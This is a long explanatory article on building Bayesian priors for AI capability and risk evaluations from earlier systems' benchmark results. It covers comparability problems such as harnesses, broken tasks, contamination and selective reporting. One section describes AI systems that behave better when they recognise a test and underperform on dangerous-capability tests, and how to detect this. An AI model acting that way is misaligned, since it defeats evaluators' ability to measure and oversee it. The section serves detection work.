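# Using past evaluation results as priors when assessing AI capabilities and risks

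## Few runs on a new system and many results from earlier ones

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do, or how it behaves, under conditions the evaluator chooses. In the simplest kind, the system attempts a set of tasks and the evaluator counts the successes. Most current systems produce their output partly at random, so a second run on the same tasks will usually give a different count, and the evaluator has to infer the underlying success rate. Bayesian statistics does this by putting a probability distribution on the unknown rate and revising it as data come in. The starting distribution can draw on older evidence, such as results from earlier systems. How much weight to give those results has become a practical question because new runs are expensive and many earlier results are available.

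The expense comes mostly from agentic evaluations, in which the system takes many steps on each task, such as reading files, running commands, calling tools, and retrying after an error. Each step requires at least one model call. A single pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, costs several hundred dollars according to *EarlyEval* (2026), and a pass over the related SWE-bench Multimodal cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three models. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, puts the cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests agents on nine benchmarks, at roughly $40,000 for one run per configuration. *HiBayES*, the paper introducing the UK AI Security Institute's framework for hierarchical Bayesian analysis, mentions token costs of hundreds of dollars to solve a single task.

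To estimate a success rate near 70% to within five percentage points at 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about 320 independent runs. At $300 a run, that costs $96,000. Twenty runs would cost $6,000, but the margin of error would be about twenty points.

Evaluators often run each task only once to save effort, but this can give misleading results. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a small OpenAI model on 27 questions that require web search. In one run, the model answered 17 correctly. After repeated runs, the most probable number of questions that it answers correctly more than 90% of the time was six.

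Meanwhile, results from earlier systems accumulate. When Ndzomga collected the public record of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, it covered 101 agents with five attempts at each of 89 tasks, or about 45,000 attempts. Half of those agents had been added within three and a half months of launch. The records for question-and-answer benchmarks are larger still. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, compiled results for more than 4,400 models on more than 21,500 questions.

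### The Beta-binomial update

The prior is the probability distribution that describes what the evaluator believes about a quantity before seeing the new data. The likelihood is the model of how probable the observed results are for each possible value of that quantity. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one gives the posterior, which describes what the evaluator should believe after seeing the data.

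For a success rate $\theta$ the calculation is about as easy as Bayesian statistics gets. Suppose that each of $n$ runs succeeds with probability $\theta$, independently of the others. The likelihood of $s$ successes is then binomial, proportional to $\theta^{s}(1-\theta)^{n-s}$. For the prior, take a Beta distribution. This is a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two positive parameters, $a$ and $b$, and a density proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$. Multiplying the two expressions just adds the exponents:

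$$\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}\times\theta^{s}(1-\theta)^{n-s}=\theta^{a+s-1}(1-\theta)^{b+n-s-1}$$

The right-hand side has the shape of another Beta distribution, so a Beta($a$, $b$) prior becomes a Beta($a+s$, $b+n-s$) posterior after $s$ successes in $n$ runs. The update adds the number of successes to the first parameter and the number of failures to the second.

The mean of a Beta($a$, $b$) distribution is $a/(a+b)$. If we write $k=a+b$, the posterior mean splits into two parts:

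$$\frac{a+s}{k+n}=\frac{k}{k+n}\cdot\frac{a}{k}+\frac{n}{k+n}\cdot\frac{s}{n}$$

This is a weighted average of the prior mean $a/k$ and the observed rate $s/n$, in which the prior's share is $k/(k+n)$. The number $k$ is called the prior weight, or the effective sample size of the prior, because the prior affects the average as much as $k$ runs would.

Two priors can have the same mean but very different weights. Beta(2, 3) and Beta(20, 30) both have a mean of 0.40, but their weights are 5 and 50. Suppose the new system then succeeds in 14 of 20 runs. The light prior makes up 5/25 of the total weight, and the posterior mean is 0.64. The heavy prior makes up 50/70, which keeps the posterior mean below 50%, at 0.49.

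An evaluator often cares less about the mean than about whether the rate $\theta$ exceeds a threshold $c$. The probability that it does is the area under the posterior curve to the right of $c$, which any statistics package can compute. Kher and colleagues use this calculation to count how many prompts in a benchmark exceed a chosen level of reliability.

### An invented example

Six earlier systems have each attempted 50 tasks. In order of release, they did as follows.

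| Order of release | Tasks solved, of 50 | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 24% |
| 2 | 16 | 32% |
| 3 | 19 | 38% |
| 4 | 23 | 46% |
| 5 | 26 | 52% |
| 6 | 30 | 60% |

Suppose an evaluator has money for 20 runs on a new system, meaning one AI system in one stated configuration. The system succeeds in 14 of them, or 70%. The evaluator must act, for example by requiring stricter safeguards, if the true success rate exceeds 60%.

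The simplest choice is to ignore the table and start from the flat prior, Beta(1, 1), under which every rate between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. The posterior is Beta(15, 7). Its mean is 15/22, or 0.68, slightly below the observed 70% because the prior is equivalent to adding one success and one failure to the 20 runs. The probability that the true rate exceeds 60% is about 0.80. But 95% of the posterior probability lies between 0.48 and 0.85, so the data are almost as consistent with a rate well below 60% as with one far above it.

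That answer would be the same if the six earlier systems had solved every task, or none. The flat prior is also an odd description of what the evaluator knew beforehand. It puts a 10% chance on a success rate below 10%, though the weakest earlier system scored 24%, and a 40% chance on a rate above 60%, which no earlier system exceeded in its 50 attempts.

The bet they should have made is less obvious. Solving 14 out of 20 tasks would look lucky compared with the six systems' combined rate of 42% (126 of 300 tasks), but fairly ordinary compared with the 60% solved by the most recent of them.

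### Exchangeable systems

Whether the old results can inform a prior depends on an assumption about how the systems relate to each other. Systems are exchangeable if their order and labels carry no information about their results. To test this, an evaluator can imagine writing the results of all seven systems on separate slips of paper, without names or dates, and shuffling them. If this loses nothing that would help predict one system's result, the systems are exchangeable.

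A prior that takes the earlier systems' rates at face value assumes that the new system's rate comes from the same process that produced theirs. The six rates show roughly where the new rate is likely to fall, and how widely such rates vary, only if that assumption holds. It looks doubtful in the example because the counts rise with every release.

The Beta-binomial update similarly assumes that the runs themselves are exchangeable, so it uses only the total, 14 of 20, and not which tasks the system solved. This omits a lot of relevant information if six of the tasks were much harder than the rest and the system failed those six.

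There is some evidence on how well the assumption holds for real agents. Ndzomga used the records of earlier agents to predict each new agent's full benchmark score from its results on a subset of the tasks. When the held-out agent was otherwise like the rest, the best method accounted for 90% of the variance in scores. This fell to 71% when only agents submitted earlier could inform the prediction, and to 65% when the held-out agents ran in an unfamiliar harness, meaning the software, tools, prompts and budget through which a system is run on a task. The predicted rankings remained much more accurate, with rank correlations of 0.90 or higher throughout. Ndzomga used regression rather than a prior, but a prior built from the same records would depend on the same resemblance between old and new agents. An accurate ranking is not enough to check whether an agent exceeds a threshold such as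 60%, because that depends on its score.

### What the prior is a prior about

The example concerns a success rate, which lies between 0 and 1 and suits a Beta distribution. Evaluators also want to estimate other quantities, and past results on one quantity don't automatically give a prior for another.

A system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is estimated to succeed half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It can be any positive length, from seconds to weeks, so a prior for it usually makes more sense on a logarithmic scale, where going from one hour to two counts the same as going from eight to sixteen. The table above can't supply such a prior because it doesn't record how long the tasks take people.

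A failure probability is the chance that a system fails on one randomly drawn use. The values of interest may be one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand, and 20 runs without a failure are very likely at either rate. The estimate then depends almost entirely on the prior.

The effect of AI help on people is how much better or worse they do at a task with the system than without it, and measuring it requires studies with human participants. UK AISI suggests that frameworks like its own could eventually predict the results of such studies from automated benchmarks. The prior would then come from a different kind of measurement, so using it would require a further argument about how benchmark scores relate to human performance.

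### Priors in published evaluation work

Most published Bayesian work on AI evaluation has started from flat or weak priors, and much of the newest work still does. Kher and colleagues use Beta(1, 1) for comparisons between two chatbots and Beta(0.5, 0.5), which leans slightly towards rates near 0 or 1, for refusals of harmful requests. They consider it an advantage that their method needs no data from other models. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) uses a uniform prior by default and proves that this ranks models in exactly the same order as their plain average scores. In that case, the Bayesian method adds a measure of uncertainty.

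Older results sometimes enter through the likelihood instead of the prior. Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, place a new model on a scale defined by six OpenAI models, each of which had attempted 50 questions ten times. Their prior over the scale is uniform. In the likelihood, they assume that a new model between two older ones answers each question correctly at the average of those two models' rates. They describe this as using prior knowledge, which is fair in the everyday sense. With 20 questions, the method still gave at least 65% probability to one position on the scale, but with ten or fewer, the most probable position fell below 50%.

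*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) estimates a prior from the same system's results on other tasks. It uses five trials per task to estimate how a system would do in sixty trials. On 3,600 graduate-level questions, the average error was 1.42 percentage points, against 13.65 for the naive calculation. However, the method shares information between tasks, and an evaluator with six old systems and one new one needs to share it between systems.

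The exceptions to the flat-prior habit are recent. Wu and colleagues summarise each earlier model's skills in a few numbers, then give the new model's numbers a normal prior with the mean and covariance of the earlier ones. They use the prior to choose the next question and sharpen the estimate, but the confidence interval keeps its guarantee, for large enough samples, even if the earlier results predict badly. They say they wanted this protection because models evolve and the prior may be wrong. Their method needed up to five times fewer questions than uniform random sampling for an interval of the same width. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use the same model of past results for an evaluator who wants to check the interval after every question and stop at any time. Their results were weaker, as poor predictions slowed the narrowing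 of the interval, and on some datasets uniform random sampling beat the more elaborate rules for choosing questions.

Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues (2026), in *BayesAME*, use past results directly in the estimate. They group benchmark questions by which earlier models got them right. The prior mean for a group is the share of earlier models that succeeded on it. Groups with similar histories have correlated priors, so an unexpected result on one group shifts the forecast for similar groups. They report better estimates than the average of a random sample gives, including for new models that perform outside the range of the old ones, where earlier critics had found such methods weak. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shrink benchmarks, is more cautious about adaptive testing in general and notes that some methods depend on well-calibrated historical data.

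A simulation by Hariri and colleagues, which they present as a side experiment, comes closest to the evaluator's situation. They invented eight models with known success rates on 30 questions, made a slightly altered "update" of each, and included between one and sixteen trials per question from the old version in the prior for the new one. When there were few new trials, including a few old ones gave more accurate rankings than a uniform prior. Including many old trials also helped at first, but did harm as new trials accumulated, because the old results kept pulling the estimates toward the old version. The simulation favored the old results in one respect, since its updates were about as likely to make a model worse as better, whereas the systems in the table only improved. Hariri and colleagues leave the question of how many old trials to use in a real evaluation to future work.

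## Judging which past results are comparable

Unusually, the six earlier systems in the example have matching records. Most evaluators have to assemble such a table from results that other people produced for other purposes, and if they select poorly, the prior will be poor however carefully they fit it. Selecting results in a fixed order and keeping a log helps.

The evaluator first states the quantity they want to estimate. In the example, this is the probability that the new system solves a task of the kind that the 50-task suite samples, given a stated harness and stated limits on tokens and time. Next, they list every record that might be relevant, including ones they expect to reject, and write down why they keep, adjust or drop each one. They should finish this before looking at the new runs, because someone who already knows that the new system solved 14 of 20 tasks can easily find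 reasons to keep the records that fit that result.

A log for the example might look like this (the extra records are invented too):

| Candidate record | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Systems 3 to 6, 50 tasks each | Keep | Same tasks, harness and limits as the new runs |
| Systems 1 and 2, on an older 52-task version of the suite | Adjust | Two tasks had faulty tests; removing them leaves the 50 that the others attempted |
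| System 6, 36 of 50, from its developer's launch post | Drop | Different harness; unknown number of attempts |
| A fine-tuned copy of system 6, 31 of 50 | Drop | Shares almost all its training with system 6 |
| 10,000 results from the six systems on short coding exercises, 85% solved | Drop | Much shorter tasks than the decision concerns |

These decisions leave the six counts given earlier.

Evaluators can also adjust by reweighting records, so that some count for more than others, or by adding a covariate to a statistical model. A covariate is a recorded feature, such as the harness version, whose effect the model can estimate and allow for. If nobody recorded the feature, neither method works, and the evaluator has to exclude the record or accept a wider prior.

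### Accuracy on fixed questions and over a wider population

"System 6 solves 60% of tasks" could be a claim about the 50 tasks in the suite or about all tasks of that kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3), uses "benchmark accuracy" for performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" for performance across all the similar questions that the benchmark's makers could have chosen.

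The two can have the same estimate but different uncertainty. Let $p_i$ be the probability that a system solves task $i$. If it attempts each of $n$ tasks once, its observed score varies around its benchmark accuracy only because its own output is random, so the variance is

$$\frac{1}{n}\cdot\text{average of }p_i(1-p_i).$$

An estimate of generalized accuracy also depends on which tasks were sampled, since another sample might have contained more hard tasks. This adds a second term to the estimate's variance, equal to the variance of $p_i$ across the population of tasks divided by $n$.

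Suppose system 6 always solves 20 of the 50 tasks, never solves 10, and solves the other 20 half the time. Its benchmark accuracy is 60%, and a single pass estimates this to within about nine percentage points at 95% confidence. If the 50 tasks are a random sample from a wider population, the margin for generalized accuracy is about fourteen points. Ten passes would cut the margin for benchmark accuracy to about three points, but the margin for generalized accuracy only to about eleven, because repeating the same tasks gives no information about other tasks.

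If the new system will attempt the same tasks as the old systems, the prior should describe benchmark accuracy, and the evaluator can even build a separate prior for each task. If the new runs or the decision involve other tasks from the same population, the prior should describe generalized accuracy and be wider. Neither kind of accuracy supports a prior for a different population of tasks, such as the work customers will give the system.

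Evaluators often fail to say whether they mean accuracy on a fixed benchmark or generalized accuracy across the wider population of test items. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, the usual standard error gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but an unnecessarily wide one for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a fixed benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population.

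Keller and colleagues use generalized linear mixed models to narrow the intervals for generalized accuracy. This type of regression here estimates both the ability of each language model and the difficulty of each question. In tests of 22 language models on three benchmarks, the regression gave similar estimates to plain averages with narrower intervals, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

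It also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question, which an average score doesn't show. Models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks. On the one about data in small tables, they answered repeated questions more consistently than on the other task, but their scores varied more from question to question. A prior from that task would be fairly precise for questions the old models had already answered, and much less precise for new ones.

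### Changes of harness, reasoning budget and elicitation

Two results for the same model can describe different systems, because the harness controls what the model sees and when a run ends, as *MedicalHarness* (2026) points out. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites Claude Opus 4.5's scores on SWE-bench Pro, a set of long software tasks, which were 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, the largest reported difference for a single model was nearly 48 points.

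A difference in scores between harnesses can be noise. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models in four harnesses on the same 15 customer-service tasks. GPT-4o's success rate varied by 0.267 across harnesses, or four tasks. But the noise in a single trial was about two tasks, so the paper presents the result as an estimate and does not test it for significance.

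*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found much smaller effects in a test of newer models on AI research and development tasks. Across three harness settings, no model's best score from three attempts changed by more than 0.035, and the models' ranking stayed the same. Average scores were more sensitive to the harness. One model's average rose by 0.055 when it moved to its own developer's harness.

*Harness-Bench* (2026) suggests that evaluators often can't correct for a harness by subtracting the same number of points from every model's score, because a harness can suit some models better than others. In its comparison of seven harnesses, Kimi K3 scored about seven points lower in Claude Code than the averages for that model and that harness would predict. To capture such differences, a statistical model needs a term for how well each model suits each harness, as well as a covariate for the harness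 itself. Evaluators can estimate that term only if several models ran in more than one harness.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measured how well rankings hold up under such changes, using nearly 31,000 runs on 22 benchmarks. Its reliability scale goes from 0, where noise determines the ranking, to 1. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for fixed pairs of model and harness, but only between 0.15 and 0.84 for the underlying models. This is a good reason to build priors from records of whole systems instead of treating each score as a property of a model.

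These figures concern rankings, but a threshold depends on scores. If a harness raises every model's score equally, Hardy and colleagues rightly leave that increase out of their calculation for models, but it would shift a prior by its full size.

Results from an older, simpler harness usually make the prior too low for a system in a better one, while results from a developer's carefully tuned harness make it too high for a system in a standard one. The most direct fix is to rerun one or two old systems in the new harness and see how much their scores change. The Center for AI Safety did something similar in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, where it checked its setup by reproducing the scores OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4.

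Comparing past results also requires checking the reasoning budget. Hardy and colleagues count GPT-5 at high effort and GPT-5 at minimal effort as two different models. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) treats the meaning of an effort setting as specific to each model, so matching effort labels isn't enough when comparing systems from different developers. The number of tokens a system used is probably a better covariate than its effort label.

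Elicitation effort, meaning how hard the evaluator worked on prompts and tools to get the system's best performance, is harder to quantify. AISI's *Science of Evaluations* series has included a structured protocol for elicitation experiments since July 2025. A past result obtained with little effort is closer to a lower bound on what the system could do, so an evaluator worried about dangerous capabilities should exclude it or adjust it upwards.

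### Broken tasks

Some tasks fail correct solutions, and others pass incorrect ones. OpenAI found many of the first kind in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks taken from real bug reports. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation, such as a function name that the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

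Those 82 tasks are 16% of the whole benchmark. If no system could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%. Results this close to that limit can make systems look more alike than they are, and a prior fitted to them would be too low and too narrow.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated pipeline with human supervision identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers identified 249. Broken tasks can raise scores as well as lower them. The engineers judged that, for 9.4% of the tasks, the main problem was tests so incomplete that a partial fix could pass.

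The best reported score on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. Even the lower count of broken tasks leaves only 531 sound ones, so the best system must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. An evaluator therefore can't correct the score by assuming that systems always fail broken tasks.

To correct past results for broken tasks, evaluators need each system's result on each task. Suppose a further review found that five of the 50 tasks in the example were broken. System 6 solved 30 of the 50. If it failed all five broken tasks, its corrected rate would be 30/45, or 67%. If it passed all five, the rate would be 25/45, or 56%. Evaluators can't tell from the total alone which side of the 60% threshold System 6 belongs on. If they have the results for each task, they can drop the five broken ones from every system's record and count again.

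A few broken tasks also matter when the required success rate is high. A researcher at METR, which measures the time horizons of AI systems, gives the example of a benchmark where broken tasks cap every score at 98%. The estimated 99% time horizon would then be zero for every model, however capable.

Dropping bad tasks from a benchmark makes it a different test from the one others used. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it uses only 484 of the 500 tasks because the rest don't work reliably on its infrastructure. It also made major changes to its harness in February 2026. Its scores therefore aren't directly comparable with those that developers report for all 500 tasks, and may not be comparable with its own earlier scores.

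### Test items seen in training

A system that saw a test's solutions during training can score well without the ability the test is supposed to measure. OpenAI's first audit checked for this exposure by giving GPT-5 the details of each SWE-bench Verified task and up to 15 turns to get another model to reveal them. It tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and a separate judge model checked that GPT-5 hadn't given away the answers in the cases with the strongest evidence of exposure. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the problem description for at least some tasks. In one case, Google's model needed only the task's identification number. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible.

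*The Price of Thinking* gives a less direct sign that a model may have recalled answers. A Claude Sonnet model at low effort correctly answered two problems from a 2025 mathematics competition with only about ten tokens each, too few for any hidden reasoning. It used 755 and 1,627 tokens on the problems in the same positions in the 2026 competition. Two problems are very little evidence, and the newer ones might be harder, but the pattern is consistent with the model recalling the older answers.

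A harness can also leak test data. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* notes a report that one of the official harnesses for a customer-service benchmark supplied worked examples that overlapped with the benchmark's test set.

If the new system will face fresh tasks, contaminated records make the prior too high. If it will face the same tasks, the direction of the error is less clear. Its developer may have trained it on more of the answers than the earlier systems saw, which would make the prior too low as a prediction of its score but still too high as an estimate of its ability. In the example, 14 successes in 20 would be hard to interpret if the tasks had been public for two years.

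The usual fix is to keep only tasks that appeared after a system's training cutoff. Where a benchmark has both older and newer tasks of similar difficulty, their age relative to the cutoff can serve as a covariate. Both methods fail if developers don't disclose the cutoff or if copies of a task existed before the benchmark did. Keeping test data secret avoids the problem for future records. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST announced a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data developers can't access.

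### Systems that recognise a test

A system might behave better when it detects an evaluation than it does in ordinary use. A prior based on past test results would then underestimate the rate of harmful behaviour. If a system underperforms on tests of dangerous capabilities, the prior will also underestimate those capabilities.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) looks for signs of such behaviour in the pattern of answers. It covers up to 192 language models and 5,067 test items from eight safety benchmarks. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates the ability of each model together with the difficulty of each item and how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. In its common form, the probability that a model with ability $\theta$ passes an item is

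$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}},$$

where $b$ is the difficulty of the item and $a$ its sharpness (here $\theta$ is an ability score, which can be any number). This gives an expected pattern of passes and failures for each model. If a model does much better on obvious tests than its results on less obvious ones predict, something about those items is affecting its behaviour.

An evaluator can't tell from an unexpected pattern what the system would do when it thinks nobody is testing it. To use test recognition as a covariate, the evaluator needs runs under realistic conditions to compare with the ordinary test runs. Reweighting the ordinary runs won't help if the system recognised all of them as tests. Without realistic runs, I expect any correction to be mostly guesswork, so it is safer to leave the records out of a prior for real-world behaviour or give them very little weight.

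The paper uses the same expected patterns to look for unannounced changes behind model APIs, the interfaces through which most evaluators access commercial systems. After such a change, results recorded under one model name may come from two different systems. An evaluator who knows when the change happened can separate the earlier results from the later ones.

### Selective testing and publication

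Records also depend on who chose to test what and which results they published. Suppose a developer runs system 6 on the 50 tasks five times and publishes only the best score. With the mixture of easy, hard and uncertain tasks described earlier, that score would be about five points too high on average. The log therefore excludes the launch post's result. The same problem arises when one record gives the best of three attempts and another gives the average, even if neither evaluator hid anything.

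If an independent evaluator has tested some of the same systems, the difference between its results and the developer's can show how much to adjust the developer's figures. Epoch AI makes this comparison for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It treats its own repeated runs as a strong estimate of each model's accuracy and checks whether developers' figures are consistent with them. A prior would then include who ran the test as a covariate.

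Missing results are harder to correct for. After its first audit, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. This was reasonable, but it means a prior based on published scores will increasingly rely on older systems and on developers who ignored the advice. An evaluator could give more weight to the few recent scores, provided the systems that have them resemble the systems that don't.

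The choice of tasks can bias results downwards. METR mostly builds tasks that current models can't do but might manage in one or two years. These tasks are useful for measuring progress, but success rates on them will tend to be lower than on a broad sample of the same kind of work.

Picking only the top models on a leaderboard overstates how capable earlier systems were, because some of the highest scores are partly luck. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) re-ranked more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard by an estimate of general ability that allows for several sources of noise. Only one model from the original top 1% stayed in the top 1%, although about 90% of that group stayed in the top 10%. An evaluator who wants to compare a new system with the best earlier ones should therefore choose them by a rule that doesn't depend on the same scores, such as release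 date or training compute.

### Shared questions and related systems

Counting the same evidence more than once makes a prior too confident. Benchmarks often share tasks. For example, the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from SWE-bench, and the 50-task version is drawn from SWE-bench Verified. An evaluator who adds up results from all three will count some attempts at the same task as evidence from different tests. Removing duplicates fixes this if the records identify each task.

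Similar questions cause a milder version of the problem. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) represents each test prompt as a list of numbers so that prompts with similar meanings lie close together. It groups nearby prompts, assumes one success rate within each group, and weights the groups equally in the overall average. The paper estimates that treating every prompt as independent can overstate the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. At those rates, 50 tasks would count as about 9 to 38 independent tasks.

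Grouping similar tasks can also change the average. On a security test, two small models had average success rates of 31% and 21%. After grouping, the estimates were 26% and 24%, but when the researchers used human labels to define the groups, the estimates were 20% and 23%, which reversed the order. The correction therefore depends a lot on who or what decides that two tasks are similar. It is safer to start by grouping tasks with the same source or grading template, and *Harness-Bench* keeps tasks with a shared template together when it splits its data.

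The systems themselves can be near-duplicates too. *AI Cartography* points out that many leaderboard entries are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. If the true rates of $m$ earlier systems have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, their average carries about as much information as

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent systems. For ten systems with a correlation of 0.5, this is 1.8. More tasks per system wouldn't raise the number, because the shortage is of independent systems.

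Related systems also pull the average towards the largest family, which may be stronger or weaker than the rest. An evaluator can keep one system from each family, split a fixed weight among its members, or include the family as a covariate. Commercial developers rarely publish a full family tree, but the developer's name is a useful substitute. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy and colleagues found that the contributor's identity explained about 9% of the variation in scores, compared with 4% for the model's architecture. They interpret this as a sign of unrecorded differences in data and training methods.

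A close relative of the new system deserves extra weight, after the evaluator allows for any rise in capability since the relative's release. If the new system is an update of system 6, for example, system 6 is the most relevant record in the table. A fine-tuned copy of system 6 would still add little once the evaluator had counted the original.

### Weighting benchmarks

Benchmarks vary in size, and pooling all their results gives the largest ones the most weight in the prior. Those in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard have between 33 and 307 tasks each. The two largest, on competitive programming and web navigation, contain 54% of the tasks, but their size doesn't make them more relevant to, say, a decision about scientific research.

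If the evaluator in the example had kept the 10,000 results on short coding exercises and combined them with the original 300 results, the overall success rate would have been 84%, almost identical to the 85% on the exercises alone. The original 300 results would have had less than 3% of the weight, even though only they include the right kind of task.

The extra results make the estimate for the exercises very precise but say little about other kinds of task. A better weight for each benchmark is proportional to

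$$\frac{1}{\tau^2+v},$$

where $v$ is the sampling variance of its average, which shrinks as results accumulate, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of true success rates between benchmarks, which doesn't. If the standard deviation between benchmarks is ten points, the original table gets 48% of the weight and the exercises get 52%. The combined rate is then 64%. With only two benchmarks, the ten points would have to be an assumption, since two averages can't show reliably how much benchmarks vary.

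*Agent Evaluation Reliability* reaches a similar conclusion about designing new tests. For a fixed number of harnesses, the error variance in a ranking of models has the form

$$H+\frac{B}{n_b}+\frac{T}{N},$$

where $n_b$ is the number of benchmarks and $N$ the total number of tasks. $H$ comes from models suiting some harnesses better than others, $B$ from models being better at some benchmarks than others, and $T$ from differences between tasks and random variation. Adding tasks reduces only the last term. In the data of Hardy and colleagues, even an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of a benchmark's model ranking by at most 0.097. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

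That result assumes that the benchmarks are about equally informative, and it concerns rankings across a wide range of agentic tasks. It doesn't mean that adding any benchmark will improve a prior for a specific purpose. The formula above would still give the short exercises about half the weight, because it doesn't account for relevance. The evaluator has to judge relevance first, and in the example dropping the exercises is still the better choice.

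### Metadata for reusable records

Most of these repairs depend on information that evaluators rarely publish. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) introduces a shared database and a standard format to encourage them to publish it. In May 2026, the database contained more than 200,000 summary results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. It accepts records from papers, leaderboards and the logs of common testing software, and can store the result of each task. Coverage is uneven. Five companies made 23 of the 24 most frequently evaluated systems.

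The database also shows how much information is missing from reported results. Batzner and colleagues calculated how often each of 31 reporting formats included various details, then averaged across the formats. Every format included the model's name, but the averages for temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is) and the maximum number of tokens were both only 23%. Because the largest sources were among the least complete, 98% of all results lacked any record of which service or software had run the model.

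Missing details like these can make a score impossible to interpret. The language model LLaMA 65B has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, because evaluators used different testing software. Batzner and colleagues reran some public evaluations and found that certain official scores of zero came from empty outputs. When run locally, the same models produced text and scored slightly above zero. An evaluator with only the summary scores would have put those zeros into a prior as evidence of very low ability.

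*Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, argues that leaderboards should require the model, harness version, dataset version and a fingerprint of the computing environment with every submission. For use in a prior, a record needs more:

- **System:** the exact model version, the date of the runs, the reasoning setting, and any known parent model.
- **Conditions:** the harness version, prompts, tools, hardware, and limits on tokens, time and retries.
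- **Tasks:** the dataset version, the date each task became public, and an identifier that reveals when two benchmarks share it.
- **Results:** the outcome of every attempt at every task, including crashes and empty outputs, with the number of attempts.
- **Scoring:** the grading method, and whether the summary is an average or a best result.
- **Source:** who ran the evaluation, their relationship to the developer, and which runs they left out.

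Results for each task are especially valuable because people often discover problems with a test long after running it. SWE-bench Verified had been in use for 18 months when OpenAI published its audit. Anyone who had kept the result for each task could remove the faulty tasks and recalculate old scores without paying for new runs.

*Every Eval Ever* accepts incomplete records, since rejecting them would exclude most existing results. It also keeps conflicting scores for the same model side by side, and contributors must correct mistakes openly instead of overwriting the original. People who use the data have more work to do as a result, but they can see that two evaluations disagreed and decide which one matches the conditions of the new test.

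## Fitting a prior to the past results

After choosing six comparable records, the evaluator has to turn them into a distribution for the new system's success rate. The main question is how much the six systems' true rates differ. A case study in the documentation of Stan, a programming language for Bayesian statistics, describes three options. Complete pooling assumes that all the systems have the same success rate, so the variance between them is zero. No pooling treats the systems as unrelated, as if that variance were infinite. Partial pooling estimates the variance from the data.

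The calculations below treat the six systems as exchangeable, even though their scores rise with each release.

### Complete pooling

The six systems solved 126 of 300 tasks. Adding 126 successes and 174 failures to the flat prior, Beta(1, 1), gives Beta(127, 175), with a mean of 0.42 and a prior weight of 302. Adding the new system's 14 successes and 6 failures gives Beta(141, 181), with a mean of 0.44 and 95% of the probability between 0.38 and 0.49. The probability that the true rate exceeds 60% is now less than one in ten million, compared with 0.80 when the same 20 runs were combined with the flat prior alone.

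This certainty is unwarranted because the calculation counts 300 attempts by other systems as if the new system had made them. Only 20 of the 322 observations, or 6%, come from the new system's own runs.

The old results are inconsistent with the assumption of a single rate. If all six systems had a true rate of 42%, sampling noise would give their observed rates a variance of about 0.42 × 0.58 / 50 = 0.0049. The observed variance is 0.0176, and sampling noise alone would produce a spread that large only about three times in a thousand. Beta(127, 175) puts 95% of its probability between 0.37 and 0.48, which excludes the observed rates of four of the six systems. Longer tests would make the problem worse, because with 5,000 tasks per system the prior would be ten times narrower.

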